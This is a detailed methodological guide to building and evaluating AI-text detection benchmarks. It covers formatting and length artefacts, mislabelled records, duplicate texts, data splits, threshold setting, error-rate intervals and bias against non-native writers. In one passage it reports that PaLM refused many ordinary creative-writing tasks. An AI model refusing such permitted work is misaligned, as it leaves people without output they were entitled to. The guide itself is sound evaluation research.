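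The COLING 2025 data no longer showed this difference in double spaces, which occurred in 4.3% of human and 6.8% of machine abstracts. But 90.6% of the human abstracts contained line breaks, compared with 26.3% of the machine ones, so the formatting features still reached an AUROC of 0.943. Removing the most obvious difference had left another that gave the class away, which is a good reason to rerun the probe after every fix.

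A high probe score doesn't always mean a corpus is defective. In GPABench2 and CHEAT, the formatting features performed close to chance, but the full probe scored well, mainly because average word length differed between the classes. Voznyuk and Grabovoy treat this as a real difference in style, and it is legitimate for a detector to use it. The difference may not hold for other generators, since ChatGPT wrote all the machine texts in both collections.

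The drop after normalising can also be misleading on its own. In M4's peer reviews, formatting alone gave an AUROC of 0.822, but removing it lowered the full probe's AUROC by only 0.005 because other features, including length, also separated the classes. A builder should therefore look at each group of features separately as well as all of them together.

### Testing whether a detector uses the formatting

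The probe shows that a corpus contains a cue, but a detector may not use it. To test whether a detector does, Voznyuk and Grabovoy made "format counterfactuals", which are machine texts with changed formatting but the same words. Their program first normalises a text, then adds formatting at the rates measured in the corpus's human texts. It breaks lines at typical lengths, puts double spaces after sentences, and restores curly quotation marks and long dashes. It then checks that the letters and digits, and their order, are unchanged.

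Any edit might change some verdicts, so they also made a placebo version of each text, using the formatting typical of the corpus's machine texts. Comparing the two versions gives the net Artifact Reliance Score:

ARS = (H − P) / N

Here N is the number of machine texts that the detector correctly identified in their original form. H is the number of those it classified as human after they received human formatting, and P is the number it classified as human after they received machine formatting. For example, a detector released with HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers, correctly identified 183 of 500 machine abstracts from M4. It classified about 106 more of those 183 as human with human formatting than with machine formatting, for a score of 0.58.

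This score covers only the machine texts that the detector caught, and those may be unusually sensitive to formatting. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore used as their main measure the fall in the average machine score over all 500 machine texts, again minus the fall under the placebo. The table gives averages for the three arXiv sets. None of the detectors had been trained on these benchmarks.

| Detector | Machine texts caught | ARS | Net fall in average score |
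|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 detector | 37.6% | 0.485 | 0.225 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 43.7% | 0.307 | 0.132 |
| RADAR | 27.4% | 0.115 | −0.004 |

The HC3 detector relied heavily on line breaks, and the GPT-2 detector relied on them somewhat less. RADAR's average score didn't change, so its ARS of 0.115 probably reflects the small and unusual group of texts that it caught. The two measures are easy to confuse. According to the study's abstract, reformatting reversed 20–27% of a detector's correct decisions, but in the results that range is the fall in the HC3 detector's average score, and the share of reversed decisions was 42–58%.

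IDMGSP is a useful control because its formatting difference is reversed, with line breaks in 24% of the machine introductions and none of the human ones. If the HC3 detector treats line breaks as a sign of human writing, machine formatting should change more verdicts than human formatting on this dataset. It did, changing 41.8% of verdicts compared with 7.9% for human formatting. On CHEAT, where the classes have similar formatting, the difference was close to zero. This pattern would not appear if the detector were simply unstable under editing.

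When Voznyuk and Grabovoy applied machine formatting to human texts that the detectors had classified correctly, no more than 2% of the verdicts changed for any detector. Formatting therefore affects these three detectors' true positive rates much more than their false positive rates.

Whitespace is only one possible formatting cue. Kirichenko describes a case where removing emphasis markers left every character of the full text the same but changed which parts counted as headings and which as prose. Every model the test applied to switched from confidently classifying the text as machine-written to classifying it as human-written. A tester therefore needs to record both what each document contains and how a program prepares it for scoring.

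### Why some detectors can't see line breaks

A detector can use a cue only if the cue survives tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps line breaks and repeated spaces, but the tokenizer of DeBERTa-v3, another pretrained language model, discards them. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained both models as detectors on the arXiv abstracts, RoBERTa's macro-F1 was between 0.995 and 0.997, and DeBERTa's was between 0.687 and 0.773.

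RoBERTa's large lead over DeBERTa in these scores came mostly from line breaks that DeBERTa never received. When the researchers normalised the training and test texts, RoBERTa's average on the arXiv sets fell by 0.225, to about 0.77, not far from DeBERTa's 0.72. Scores on a corpus with formatting artefacts are therefore not comparable between detectors with different tokenizers.

The researchers next tested the RoBERTa detectors on four sets of texts from outside the M4 family. Detectors trained on the raw arXiv abstracts had a macro-F1 of 0.333 on all four. When the classes are equal in size, a detector that gives every text the same label gets this score. Detectors trained on normalised abstracts averaged 0.652. Those trained on the normalised COLING abstracts averaged about 0.74, but those trained on the normalised M4 abstracts averaged only 0.53.

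Normalising helped much less when the original data had no formatting problem. Averaged over all ten training sets, it raised RoBERTa's score on unfamiliar benchmarks by only 0.030, from 0.662 to 0.692. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks shrank from 0.320 to 0.216, mostly because the score on familiar data fell by 0.074. That lower score is still more accurate, because part of the old one came from counting line breaks.

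Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tried keeping the formatting and giving less weight to training examples that the surface probe already classified with confidence, but normalising was simpler and worked better. On the arXiv sets, the probe's confidence was so high that almost every example lost its weight, and the detectors could end up giving every text the same label.

They recommend normalising human documents to the same form as the machine texts before release, and publishing the probe's score with the corpus. Running the same program over both classes is safest, because cleaning only one can create a new difference. Builders should also keep the raw files, since a detector in use will receive text with varied formatting.

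A low probe score doesn't guarantee that detectors trained on the corpus will work elsewhere. Across the ten sets, the score correlated strongly with how much the HC3 detector relied on formatting (rank correlation 0.94), but not clearly with how much performance fell on unfamiliar benchmarks (−0.16). Ten sets are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the second doesn't support using the probe to predict transfer.

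### How much formatting matters in RAID

Formatting does not always have as large an effect as in the arXiv sets. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on RAID in which several detectors caught more than 99% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate. The organisers searched the data for giveaways and found two: the human abstracts had regular line breaks that the machine ones lacked, and the generated recipes had numbered steps while the human ones were in paragraphs.

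They removed the most obvious cases by hand and trained one RoBERTa classifier on the original data and another on the cleaned data. The score fell from 92.67 to 89.67, a difference they called "small but significant". They didn't yet have enough evidence to say whether such artefacts explained the competition's high scores.

Three points probably underestimates the effect on the affected texts. The organisers removed only the worst examples, and the two giveaways they describe affect abstracts and recipes, two of RAID's eight domains. If the effect is limited to those domains, an average over all eight will understate it.

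At a 5% false positive rate, one of the competition's weaker entries caught 98.8% of machine-generated recipes and 83.1% of machine-generated abstracts. It also caught 40.5% of machine-generated Reddit posts, but only 3.1% to 7.3% of machine-generated text in the other five domains, about what random guessing would achieve. Recipes and abstracts are also the two domains where the organisers found formatting differences, which may explain the detector's high scores there. The organisers suggest that detectors in general found these domains easy for a different reason: both genres are formulaic. Separate scores for each domain on the cleaned data would help settle the question.

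The recipes also show that artefacts can be hard to tell from style. Numbering the steps may be a real habit of chat models, in which case a detector can fairly use it. But the people who wrote the human recipes may have numbered their steps too, and the program that collected the pages may have removed the numbers. A builder can check by comparing some of the stored recipes with the original web pages.

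### Matching length and topic

After formatting, the builder should check length. Either the human or the machine texts can be longer. In the HC3 data that Gritsai and colleagues examined, the median machine text was 2.4 times as long as the median human one, while in M4 the average human text was about twice as long as the average machine text. HLPC also has large length differences between its four cells.

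The easiest test is to measure how well length alone separates the classes. In the ten scientific sets, length had an AUROC of 0.78 for M4's peer reviews and for IDMGSP, but no more than 0.67 for the others. The median human review in M4 had 2,173 words and the median machine review 1,026.

Asking a generator for a certain length doesn't guarantee it. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) gave five models prompts that were based on human short stories and included an approximate word count. The share of stories within 10% of the target ranged from 9.6% for GPT-5.4 to 38.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 fell short by about 3,000 words on average, or roughly half the average target.

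The usual remedy is to select texts by length after generation. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) matched each human answer in two question-and-answer collections with a machine answer whose word count was within 20% of the human answer's. In HC3, this kept 23,105 of the 23,363 answers in each class. A 100-word human answer can still be matched with a machine answer of up to 120 words, so if the machine answer is nearly always longer, length can still help distinguish the classes. Rerunning the length-only test would reveal this. If the matched answers respond to different questions, they also no longer share a topic. Matching only answers to the same question would avoid this problem.

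Length matching can also show that a result was sound. Russell and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI fiction from narrative features, such as flashbacks or a narrator who spells out the theme. In their test set, the human stories averaged 6,418 words and the AI stories 4,523, so the classifier could have been picking up length indirectly. A classifier that used only word counts had a macro-F1 of 55.9%.

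To check whether story length gave the class away, they divided the range of human story lengths into ten bands, each containing a tenth of the human stories, and drew AI stories at random to fill each band equally. This left 1,377 stories in each class, with median lengths of 4,973 and 4,951 words. Without retraining, the narrative classifier had a macro-F1 of 93.2% on both the full test set and the matched one. When they split the matched stories into short, medium and long groups, it scored 91.6%, 94.3% and 93.7%.

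The two macro-F1 scores of 93.2% are not strictly comparable, because macro-F1 depends on the proportions of human and AI stories. The full test set had five AI stories for every human one, while the matched set had equal numbers. Balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of human stories and the percentage of AI stories labeled correctly, doesn't depend on those proportions. It was also 93.2% on both sets, so the conclusion holds.

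However, selecting by length can change the mix of generators. The median GPT-5.4 and Claude stories had more than 6,000 words, while those from the other three models had about 3,000 or fewer, so most of the long AI stories in the matched set probably came from GPT-5.4 and Claude. If one of those models is easier to detect, the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of the generator. Matching lengths separately for each generator can avoid this, as long as every generator has written enough long texts.

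Topic needs a similar check, although basing each of the model's prompts on a human document removes most of the topic differences between the classes. Russell and colleagues had a language model assign each story to a subject category and tested whether the narrative classifier's accuracy varied among the six topics with at least 20 prompts. They found no significant difference (p = 0.46), but with so few prompts in some topics, the test could have missed a modest difference.

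That result shows detection was about equally hard across topics, but not whether the human and machine texts had the same topics. To test that, a builder can train a classifier to tell human from machine text using only the topic labels. If the topics match, its AUROC should be close to 0.5.

### Comparing the labels with the source files

Labels can be wrong even when the original data was right. In DetectRL's prepared evaluation set, 336 of the 1,008 "human" records contained machine text. Shill and Nandi found the same mislabelling in 10,847 of 32,574 records in the corresponding training set. The share is almost exactly a third in both sets, which suggests a systematic mistake in the program that built them. A detector trained on that set would learn to call some machine texts human.

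With an error of this size, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.83, because it could rank the mislabelled third no better than chance against the machine class. At a 1% false positive limit, the mislabelled texts would also raise the threshold. If they resemble the rest of the machine texts, the measured true positive rate would be about 3%.

Shill and Nandi confirmed the fault by matching the records to the source files, which store the human and machine versions of each item under separate names. They compared texts by their trigrams, or sequences of three characters. A mislabelled record shares nearly all of its trigrams with the machine version and far fewer with the human one. Small changes in spacing or punctuation have little effect on the result, so the method still works on cleaned texts. Their sampling program repeats the check on every run and rejects any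 sample that fails.

This check requires an identifier linking each record to its source item. Without one, the builder would have to search the whole source collection for every text or read a sample by hand. Reading a sample would easily miss a rare error, but if a third of the labels were wrong, 20 randomly chosen "human" texts would almost certainly include several machine-generated ones.

### Refusals and chat-style openings

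Chat models often add remarks to their answers or refuse the task. If the builder saves the output unchecked, these remarks and refusals become part of the machine class. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, read a sample of DetectRL's machine texts, noted the typical phrases, and then searched all 56,000 machine entries for similar wording. They found it in 20,325. The table assumes that each generator wrote a quarter of the entries.

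| Generator | Entries with a match | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant | 98.5% | openings such as "Here is" |
| PaLM | 30% | refusals |
| Llama 2 70B | 14% | openings such as "Here is" |
| ChatGPT | 2% | words from the task, such as "abstract" |

Some matches are false alarms, especially for task words, which can occur in ordinary prose. The figure for Claude is reliable, because 94.7% of its texts began with a phrase like "Here is". PaLM refused 396 of 700 creative-writing tasks when the prompt included human examples, perhaps because it classified some of the examples as harmful. Refusals are machine-written, but detecting hundreds of near-identical ones is a poor test of whether a detector can recognise a machine-written story.

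To test whether a detector would learn the opening phrase, Dingfelder and Riess trained one RoBERTa classifier on the Claude data and another on a cleaned version. They put a sentence beginning "Here is a 7 sentence abstract" in front of 560 human texts. The classifier trained on the original data labelled 492 of these texts machine-written, compared with 16 for the one trained on the cleaned data.

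However, cleaning didn't improve the detector on unfamiliar text. When trained on Claude's arXiv abstracts and tested on other domains and generators, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.878 with the original training data and about 0.85 with the cleaned data. It had evidently learned other features besides the opening phrase. By contrast, the RoBERTa detectors trained on raw arXiv abstracts failed completely once the line breaks were gone. A shortcut in the training data can do a lot of damage or hardly any, so its effect is worth measuring in each case.

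Dingfelder and Riess left it to later work to determine how much these phrases inflated DetectRL's published scores. False positive rates are safer, at least when the tester uses a detector trained on other data and sets its threshold on human texts, because Shill and Nandi point out that DetectRL's human texts never open with such phrases.

Removing the phrases makes the test more realistic, since most people would delete "Here is the abstract" before submitting the text. Dingfelder and Riess removed refusals entirely. For openings, their program cut everything from the phrase to the next colon or the end of the sentence, which sometimes removed too much or too little. To find texts cut too heavily, they looked for ones now much shorter than their human counterparts. To find leftover phrases, they used a classifier trained on the uncleaned data, which still gave high machine scores to texts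 containing them. They then had GPT-4.1 mini clean the doubtful cases, with instructions to change nothing else.

A second model used to clean the text may reword it and leave traces of its own. To prevent this, a program can check that the cleaned text is an exact, continuous part of the original. When a refusal must be removed, the builder can ask the generator for a new text or also remove the matched human document, so that the classes stay the same size.

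### Duplicate texts

The last check is for repeated documents. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that the 15,000 human abstracts in M4's arXiv set include only about 3,000 different ones, each stored about five times, once for every generator. They also searched for near-duplicates, defined as texts with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8. Jaccard similarity is the number of text fragments two documents share, divided by the number of different fragments in the two combined. Near-duplicates made up 49.5% of M4's arXiv set and 55.1% of the COLING peer reviews, but only 0.01% of SemEval-2024's arXiv set.

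Copies make a false positive rate look more precise than it is. If a detector flags 30 of 3,000 different abstracts, it will produce 150 false positives among 15,000 texts when the file contains five copies of each abstract. The rate is 1% either way, but a tester who treats the copies as separate texts would calculate a 95% margin of error of about 0.16 percentage points, when the real margin is about 0.36.

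Duplicates had very little effect on the scores of trained detectors in these sets, although a random split can inflate scores by putting one copy in the training data and another in the test data. Keeping near-duplicates on the same side of the split changed the average macro-F1 by 0.005 for RoBERTa and 0.006 for DeBERTa. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore treat duplication mainly as a problem of sample size. It could matter more for a detector that memorises its training texts, so the builder should still remove extra copies or give them a shared identifier.

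A search for duplicates should also look for machine texts that copy memorised passages from the human ones. Russell and colleagues searched for 13-word sequences that an AI story shared with its human counterpart, and for longer stretches of nearly identical text. They flagged 352 of 50,672 AI stories (0.7%), mostly versions of classics such as *Heart of Darkness* and *The Yellow Wallpaper*. Removing every prompt with a high-risk story raised the narrative classifier's macro-F1 only from 93.18% to 93.23%. A corpus based on famous texts could contain a much higher share of copied passages.

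## Splitting the data, setting the threshold and estimating error rates

Careless splitting can produce misleading scores even when the corpus has no giveaways. A trained detector needs separate texts for training and testing, and every detector needs one set of human texts to set its threshold and another to check it. In a matched corpus, all versions of a source item must stay in the same split.

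### Keeping versions of a document together

Suppose a corpus has four versions of each source item, and the builder randomly assigns each text to training (80%) or testing (20%). About 99% of the test texts will then have at least one other version of the same item in the training data, often with the same names, figures and phrases. The test score will therefore partly measure how well the classifier remembers the training texts. Memory can raise the score when a paraphraser has barely changed a machine original, as BART often did in Lau and Zubiaga's corpus, because the classifier can get the paraphrase right by remembering the original. It can also lower the score, because a model's paraphrase of a human text resembles a training text labelled "human", and the classifier may call it human when it would otherwise have recognised the machine wording.

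The builder can prevent this by assigning whole source items to training or testing, so that all versions of an item are in the same set. If the dataset has no identifiers linking versions to their source items, the builder has to search for overlaps between the sets. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) removed every training text that shared a run of 30 tokens with a test text. This catches copied passages, but a thorough paraphrase may share no run that long.

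Different documents on the same topic can also leak information. *AI Generated Text Detection* (2026) pooled 124,195 texts on 20 topics. After a random split, even logistic regression had suspiciously high accuracy, because it had learned vocabulary specific to each topic. The study then put eight whole topics in the validation set, which researchers use to choose a detector's settings, and seven others in the test set. The effect of leakage can be much smaller. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy kept near-duplicates in the same split, scores fell by less than 0.01. Grouping is still worthwhile, because it takes little work and a builder can't know the size of the effect in advance.

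### Holding out a generator, a domain or a paraphraser

Keeping items together shows how a detector handles new documents of a familiar kind. Other splits test it on something that the training data lacked altogether:

| Missing from the training data | What the test shows |
|---|---|
| The test set's source items | whether the detector works on new documents of the same kind |
| One generator | whether it would catch a model released after its training |
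| One domain | whether it works on an unfamiliar kind of writing |
| One paraphraser | whether it recognises reworded machine text in general or only one program's habits |
| A whole dataset | whether it copes with all of these changes and a different way of collecting texts |

The tester usually repeats such a test, leaving out each generator or domain in turn. *MD-ProTector* (2026) does this on MAGE, a large detection corpus with separate tests for held-out domains and held-out generator families.

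Training and test sets should differ in only one respect at a time. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) introduced a corpus whose machine texts come from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 in the training set, and from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the paraphraser PEGASUS in the test set. The human texts also change, from a mixture of news, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts to scientific articles only. If a detector does worse on the test set, nobody can tell whether the new generators or the new human texts are responsible. All the paraphrases are also in the machine class, so the effect of machine authorship can't be separated from the effect of rewording.

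A detector with a low false positive rate on text like its training data can have a much higher one in another domain. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, trained a naive Bayes classifier, which weighs the individual words in a text, on Czech news, fiction and non-fiction. It wrongly flagged 1.0% of new human texts from the same collection, but 80.2% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

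A detector that does well on one kind of text after training on another may do much worse when the two are swapped. SPADE, a detector built by Jiang and colleagues, had an F1 score of 99.5% on English after training on German, but 64.5% on German after training on English.

Likelihood detectors need no training examples, but their developers still use particular datasets to choose settings and thresholds. Tufts and colleagues therefore listed the datasets used to develop each of the seven detectors they tested, and excluded those datasets from their evaluation.

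When the domain changes, a detector's ranking of texts often holds up better than its threshold. On a part of MAGE with new domains and GPT-4 as a new generator, a classifier in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* had an AUROC of 0.969. If human and machine scores follow bell curves of equal width, a well-placed threshold at that AUROC gives an average recall of about 91% over the two classes. The classifier's actual average recall was 76.0% because its threshold was in the wrong place, even though it still scored most machine texts above most human ones.

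### Fixing the threshold before measuring anything

Shill and Nandi set a threshold in a way that other testers can copy:

1. Divide the unaltered human texts into two halves, one for calibration and one for evaluation.
2. Score the calibration half and set the threshold at the 99th percentile, so that about 1% of those texts score above it.
3. Apply the threshold to the evaluation half to check the false positive rate.
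4. Apply the same threshold to the machine texts and to every other group or condition.

The RAID sample had 1,440 human texts, so each half had 720. At its chosen threshold, Binoculars flagged 6 of the 720 human texts in the evaluation half (0.8%) and 531 of the 720 machine texts (74%). Across all nine detectors, the average false positive rate on the evaluation half was 1.1%, close to the intended 1%.

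If the corpus is small, the tester can swap the halves, repeat the procedure and average the results, so every human text contributes to the measured rate. In a matched corpus, the tester should keep all texts from the same source item in the same half. Adding human paraphrases to the calibration half can change the threshold.

A tester who calculates the false positive rate on the calibration texts instead of the held-out half will always get about 1%, because the threshold was chosen to give that rate. Tufts and colleagues, like many others, read the true positive rate from the ROC curve of the test set, so their threshold is also set on the texts being tested. This figure is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't show whether the threshold would give the same false positive rate on new human texts.

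Refitting the threshold for each condition hides changes in the false positive rate. In the twenty example scores from the explanation of the metrics, a threshold of 0.65 gave an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 60%. Suppose a new condition, such as shorter texts, raises every score by 0.25. At 0.65, the detector now flags three of the ten human texts and nine of the ten machine texts. A tester who refits the threshold to a 10% FPR will move it to 0.90 and again report 10% and 60%, although a user who kept the old threshold would wrongly flag three times as many human texts as before.

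Shill and Nandi criticise the DetectRL benchmark for choosing its thresholds on the evaluation set itself. It set a new threshold for each condition by maximising Youden's J, which is the TPR minus the FPR. Youden's J also counts a false accusation as no worse than a miss. On the twenty example scores, maximising it would give a threshold of about 0.5 and an FPR of 20%.

Tuning on the test set also makes weak detectors look better than they are. A detector that scores texts at random has a true accuracy of 50%. If the tester picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the test set, the measured accuracy would average about 62% with ten human and ten machine texts, and about 53% with 150 of each.

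### Reporting at a low false positive rate

Tufts and colleagues show why testers should report the true positive rate (TPR) at the false positive rate users will accept. Across their tasks, detectors and generators, AUROC correlated most closely with the TPR at false positive rates between 40% and 60%. At the low false positive rates that matter in practice, the correlation was weaker, at about 0.75.

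Small changes in the limit on the false positive rate (FPR) can matter. LogRank, a likelihood method, caught 9% of the machine texts at a 1% FPR and 40% at a 5% FPR, so SPADE's results, which are for a 5% FPR, aren't comparable with results for 1%. According to Kirichenko, a 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 excerpts from six everyday genres, and only one commercial system could still detect machine text at a limit of 0.5%.

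The texts used to set the threshold matter as much as the limit on false positives. Tufts and colleagues chose long human texts, partly because these are easier to recognise as human. In their abstract-writing task, the human texts averaged 2,082 tokens and the machine texts 428. A threshold based on the long texts might flag more than 1% of human texts that are as short as the machine ones, so the reported catch rates may overstate performance in everyday use.

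### How many human texts a claim needs

The precision of an estimated false positive rate depends on the number of human texts, not machine texts. With 300 human texts, a 1% rate means three false positives. The table gives exact 95% intervals, which show the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each result. These intervals are valid if the threshold was fixed in advance and the texts are independent.

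| Human texts | False positives | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 0.02% to 3.7% |
| 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 0.2% to 4.7% |
| 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 0.3% to 2.3% |
| 720 | 6 | 0.8% | 0.3% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Lau and Zubiaga's full test has 300 human texts, and their comparisons with only human originals or only human paraphrases have 150. With 150 texts, a 1% limit on the false positive rate depends on one or two of them, so a single unusual tweet can noticeably change the TPR. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) also uses small test sets, with 150 human texts for each of its main datasets.

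A large test set may contain relatively few human-written texts. The version of RAID's test data in *MD-ProTector* has 112,317 texts, but only 3,232 are human-written. That is enough to measure a 1% false positive rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, but an estimate of 0.1% would be based on about three false positives.

The number of texts needed depends on the claim:

| Claim | For a rate of 1% | For a rate of 0.1% |
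|---|---|---|
| The rate is below this figure, after no false positives | 299 texts | 2,995 texts |
| The rate is below this figure, after six false positives | about 1,200 texts | about 12,000 texts |
| The rate is this figure, give or take half of it | about 1,500 texts | about 15,000 texts |

The first two rows use a one-sided 95% limit. If a detector's true error rate is exactly 1%, no amount of data can show that it is below 1%, so a developer who wants to advertise that figure needs a detector whose true rate is lower.

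The threshold also has sampling error. With 720 calibration texts, the 99th percentile depends on the seven or eight highest scores, so a threshold meant to give a 1% false positive rate could have a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 2%. Testing on the evaluation half can detect a large deviation from 1% but not a small one.

Trained detectors' results also vary between training runs. Jiang and colleagues trained ImBD, a detector that fine-tunes the scoring model behind Fast-DetectGPT, three times on different samples. With LLaMA-3.1-8B as the scoring model, its AUROC on RAID averaged 93.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. But its TPR at a 5% FPR averaged 67.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.8 points, so a single run could have greatly overstated or understated ImBD's performance.

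### Resampling by source item

The exact intervals are too narrow when texts are related. If a detector flags a human original because its subject is formulaic, it will probably flag the paraphrase too, so the second error adds little information. For m versions of each item, the effective number of independent texts is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of texts and ρ is the correlation between errors on versions of the same item. Take 150 human originals and their 150 paraphrases. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 texts are worth about 200 independent ones, and if ρ is 1, they are worth only 150.

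A bootstrap can account for this without an estimate of ρ. The program draws source items at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, and includes all versions of each item it draws. It then recalculates every rate and repeats the process, perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each rate form its interval.

Shill and Nandi also refitted the threshold in each of their 1,000 bootstrap rounds, so their intervals include the sampling error in the threshold. All conditions within a round share one threshold, so this differs from refitting it for each condition.

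Keeping items together also improves comparisons between cells. When each round contains both the original and the paraphrase of an item, differences in how hard the items are to classify mostly cancel out. The tester should calculate an interval for the difference itself, because two rates can have overlapping intervals and still differ reliably.

The bootstrap fails when false positives are very rare. If the detector flagged no human texts, every round will give a rate of zero, so the exact method is better. The source item is also sometimes the wrong unit to resample. If five people wrote all the human paraphrases, the program should resample writers instead, although no method can get a reliable interval from only five. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) avoided having several texts by the same writer by keeping one randomly chosen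 Reddit post per user.

### How often a flag is right

The true and false positive rates don't tell a teacher how likely it is that a flagged essay came from a machine. That probability, the precision, also depends on prevalence, the share of all incoming texts that machines wrote. If π is the prevalence, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The table applies this to 10,000 texts, with a TPR of 74%, as Shill and Nandi measured for Binoculars, and an FPR of 1%.

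| Prevalence | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,700 | 50 | 99% | 86.5% |
| 5% | 370 | 95 | 80% | 97.8% |
| 1% | 74 | 99 | 43% | 98.8% |

When 1% of the texts are LLM-generated, more than half of the flagged texts are human-written, even though the detector's error rates are unchanged.

A balanced test set doesn't distort the TPR or the FPR, because each is calculated from only one class. Doubling the number of machine texts leaves the FPR unchanged, as long as the kinds of text in each class stay the same. Precision and accuracy are calculated from both classes, so their values in a balanced test apply only where half the texts are machine-written.

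Accuracy rises in the table while precision falls, because most texts are human-written and the detector is usually right about those. At a prevalence of 1%, the detector's accuracy is slightly below the 99% that a program that never flags anything would get.

Uncertainty about the FPR makes precision even less certain. If the 1% rate came from three false positives in 300 texts, the true rate could be from 0.2% to 2.9%. At a prevalence of 5%, precision would then be between 57% and 95%. Users rarely know the prevalence, so a tester can report precision at several plausible prevalences.

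### Short texts

A threshold that works on full-length documents can fail badly on short ones. Shill and Nandi shortened a fifth of their RAID documents to 50, 100 and 200 words and kept the thresholds they had set for a 1% FPR. On 50-word texts, RADAR's TPR rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. Even with equal numbers of human and machine texts, only about 55% of its flags would be right. A tester who shortened only the machine texts would have missed the false positives and concluded that RADAR works best on short passages.

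Fast-DetectGPT failed in the opposite way. Its TPR fell from 72% to 32%, but its FPR stayed at 1%. The formula for its score, (log p(x) − μ) / σ, helps explain this. For machine text, the numerator grows in proportion to length, but the standard deviation σ grows only with the square root of length, so a text a quarter as long gets about half the score. Human scores stay centred near zero with much the same spread, so few cross the threshold. Binoculars remained stable at every length.

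In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues reported much better results on short texts with SPADE. Their detector learns two soft prompts, one for human text and one for machine text. A soft prompt is a sequence of trained numerical vectors that a language model processes before the text itself. The score is

log q(x | machine prompt) − log q(x | human prompt)

where q(x | prompt) is the probability that the model gives text x after that prompt. The table shows AUROCs for the creative writing in EvoBench, a benchmark that SPADE wasn't trained on.

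| Detector | Full text | First 75 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 0.998 | 0.982 |
| ImBD | 0.987 | 0.886 |
| Binoculars | 0.828 | 0.787 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.807 | 0.787 |

SPADE and ImBD performed almost equally on full texts, so SPADE's advantage over ImBD comes from shorter texts. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT were far behind even on full texts, probably because all four detectors used Qwen3-8B as the language model. On RAID, Binoculars detected 37.1% of machine texts with Qwen3-8B and 70.1% with LLaMA-3.1-8B.

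These results show that 75 tokens can be enough to rank machine texts above human ones, at least in a domain where SPADE is almost perfect on longer texts. They don't show whether a threshold set on full-length documents would still work on short texts, and RADAR's did not. A tester can check this by reporting the FPR for several length ranges. If it varies, each range needs its own threshold and enough human texts to set it. Without those texts, the detector should have a minimum length and leave anything shorter unclassified.

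### Different groups of writers

An average false positive rate of 1% can hide a much higher rate for some people. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had lower perplexity than the rest.

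A gap of 56 points is far too large to be sampling error, even with fewer than 100 essays in each group. But the groups differed in age, task and source as well as native language, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. Liang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, after which the detectors flagged 56.7% of them. This suggests that simple vocabulary contributes to false positives, but the detectors may also have flagged those essays because ChatGPT had rewritten them.

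Later studies differ on how general the problem is. Kirichenko cites a 2026 test by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems flagged English learners' essays more often. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026), however, cites evidence that carefully developed detectors don't necessarily disadvantage non-native writers.

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech with three kinds of detector and found no systematic bias. Their naive Bayes classifier flagged 8.7% of 450 essays by non-native speakers and 6.2% of 450 by native schoolchildren. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a real gap of up to about six points. Among more advanced writers, the classifier flagged 24.1% of both groups. Each group had only 29 essays, so the confidence interval for each rate runs from about 10% to 44%, and the equal rates are only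 weak evidence against bias.

Al Ali and colleagues' perplexity measurements are more informative. With the same method, non-native writers' texts had lower perplexity than native writers' texts among the English essays from 2023, but higher perplexity among the Czech ones. They explain that a limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, while grammatical errors make it less so. The errors have the larger effect in Czech, which has more complex word endings. A result for one language therefore can't replace a test in another.

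Comparing two versions of the same manuscript avoids many of the differences between groups. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) uses 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers, before and after professional editing. One of the researchers works for the company that did the editing. On documents from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 detectors at their public settings ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100.0% for a log-rank method. Rates near 100% mostly show that a default threshold was useless for this kind of text, and they can't show bias without a comparison group of native writers.

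Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered that of a classifier trained on MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6%. Better English therefore does not always protect writers from false accusations.

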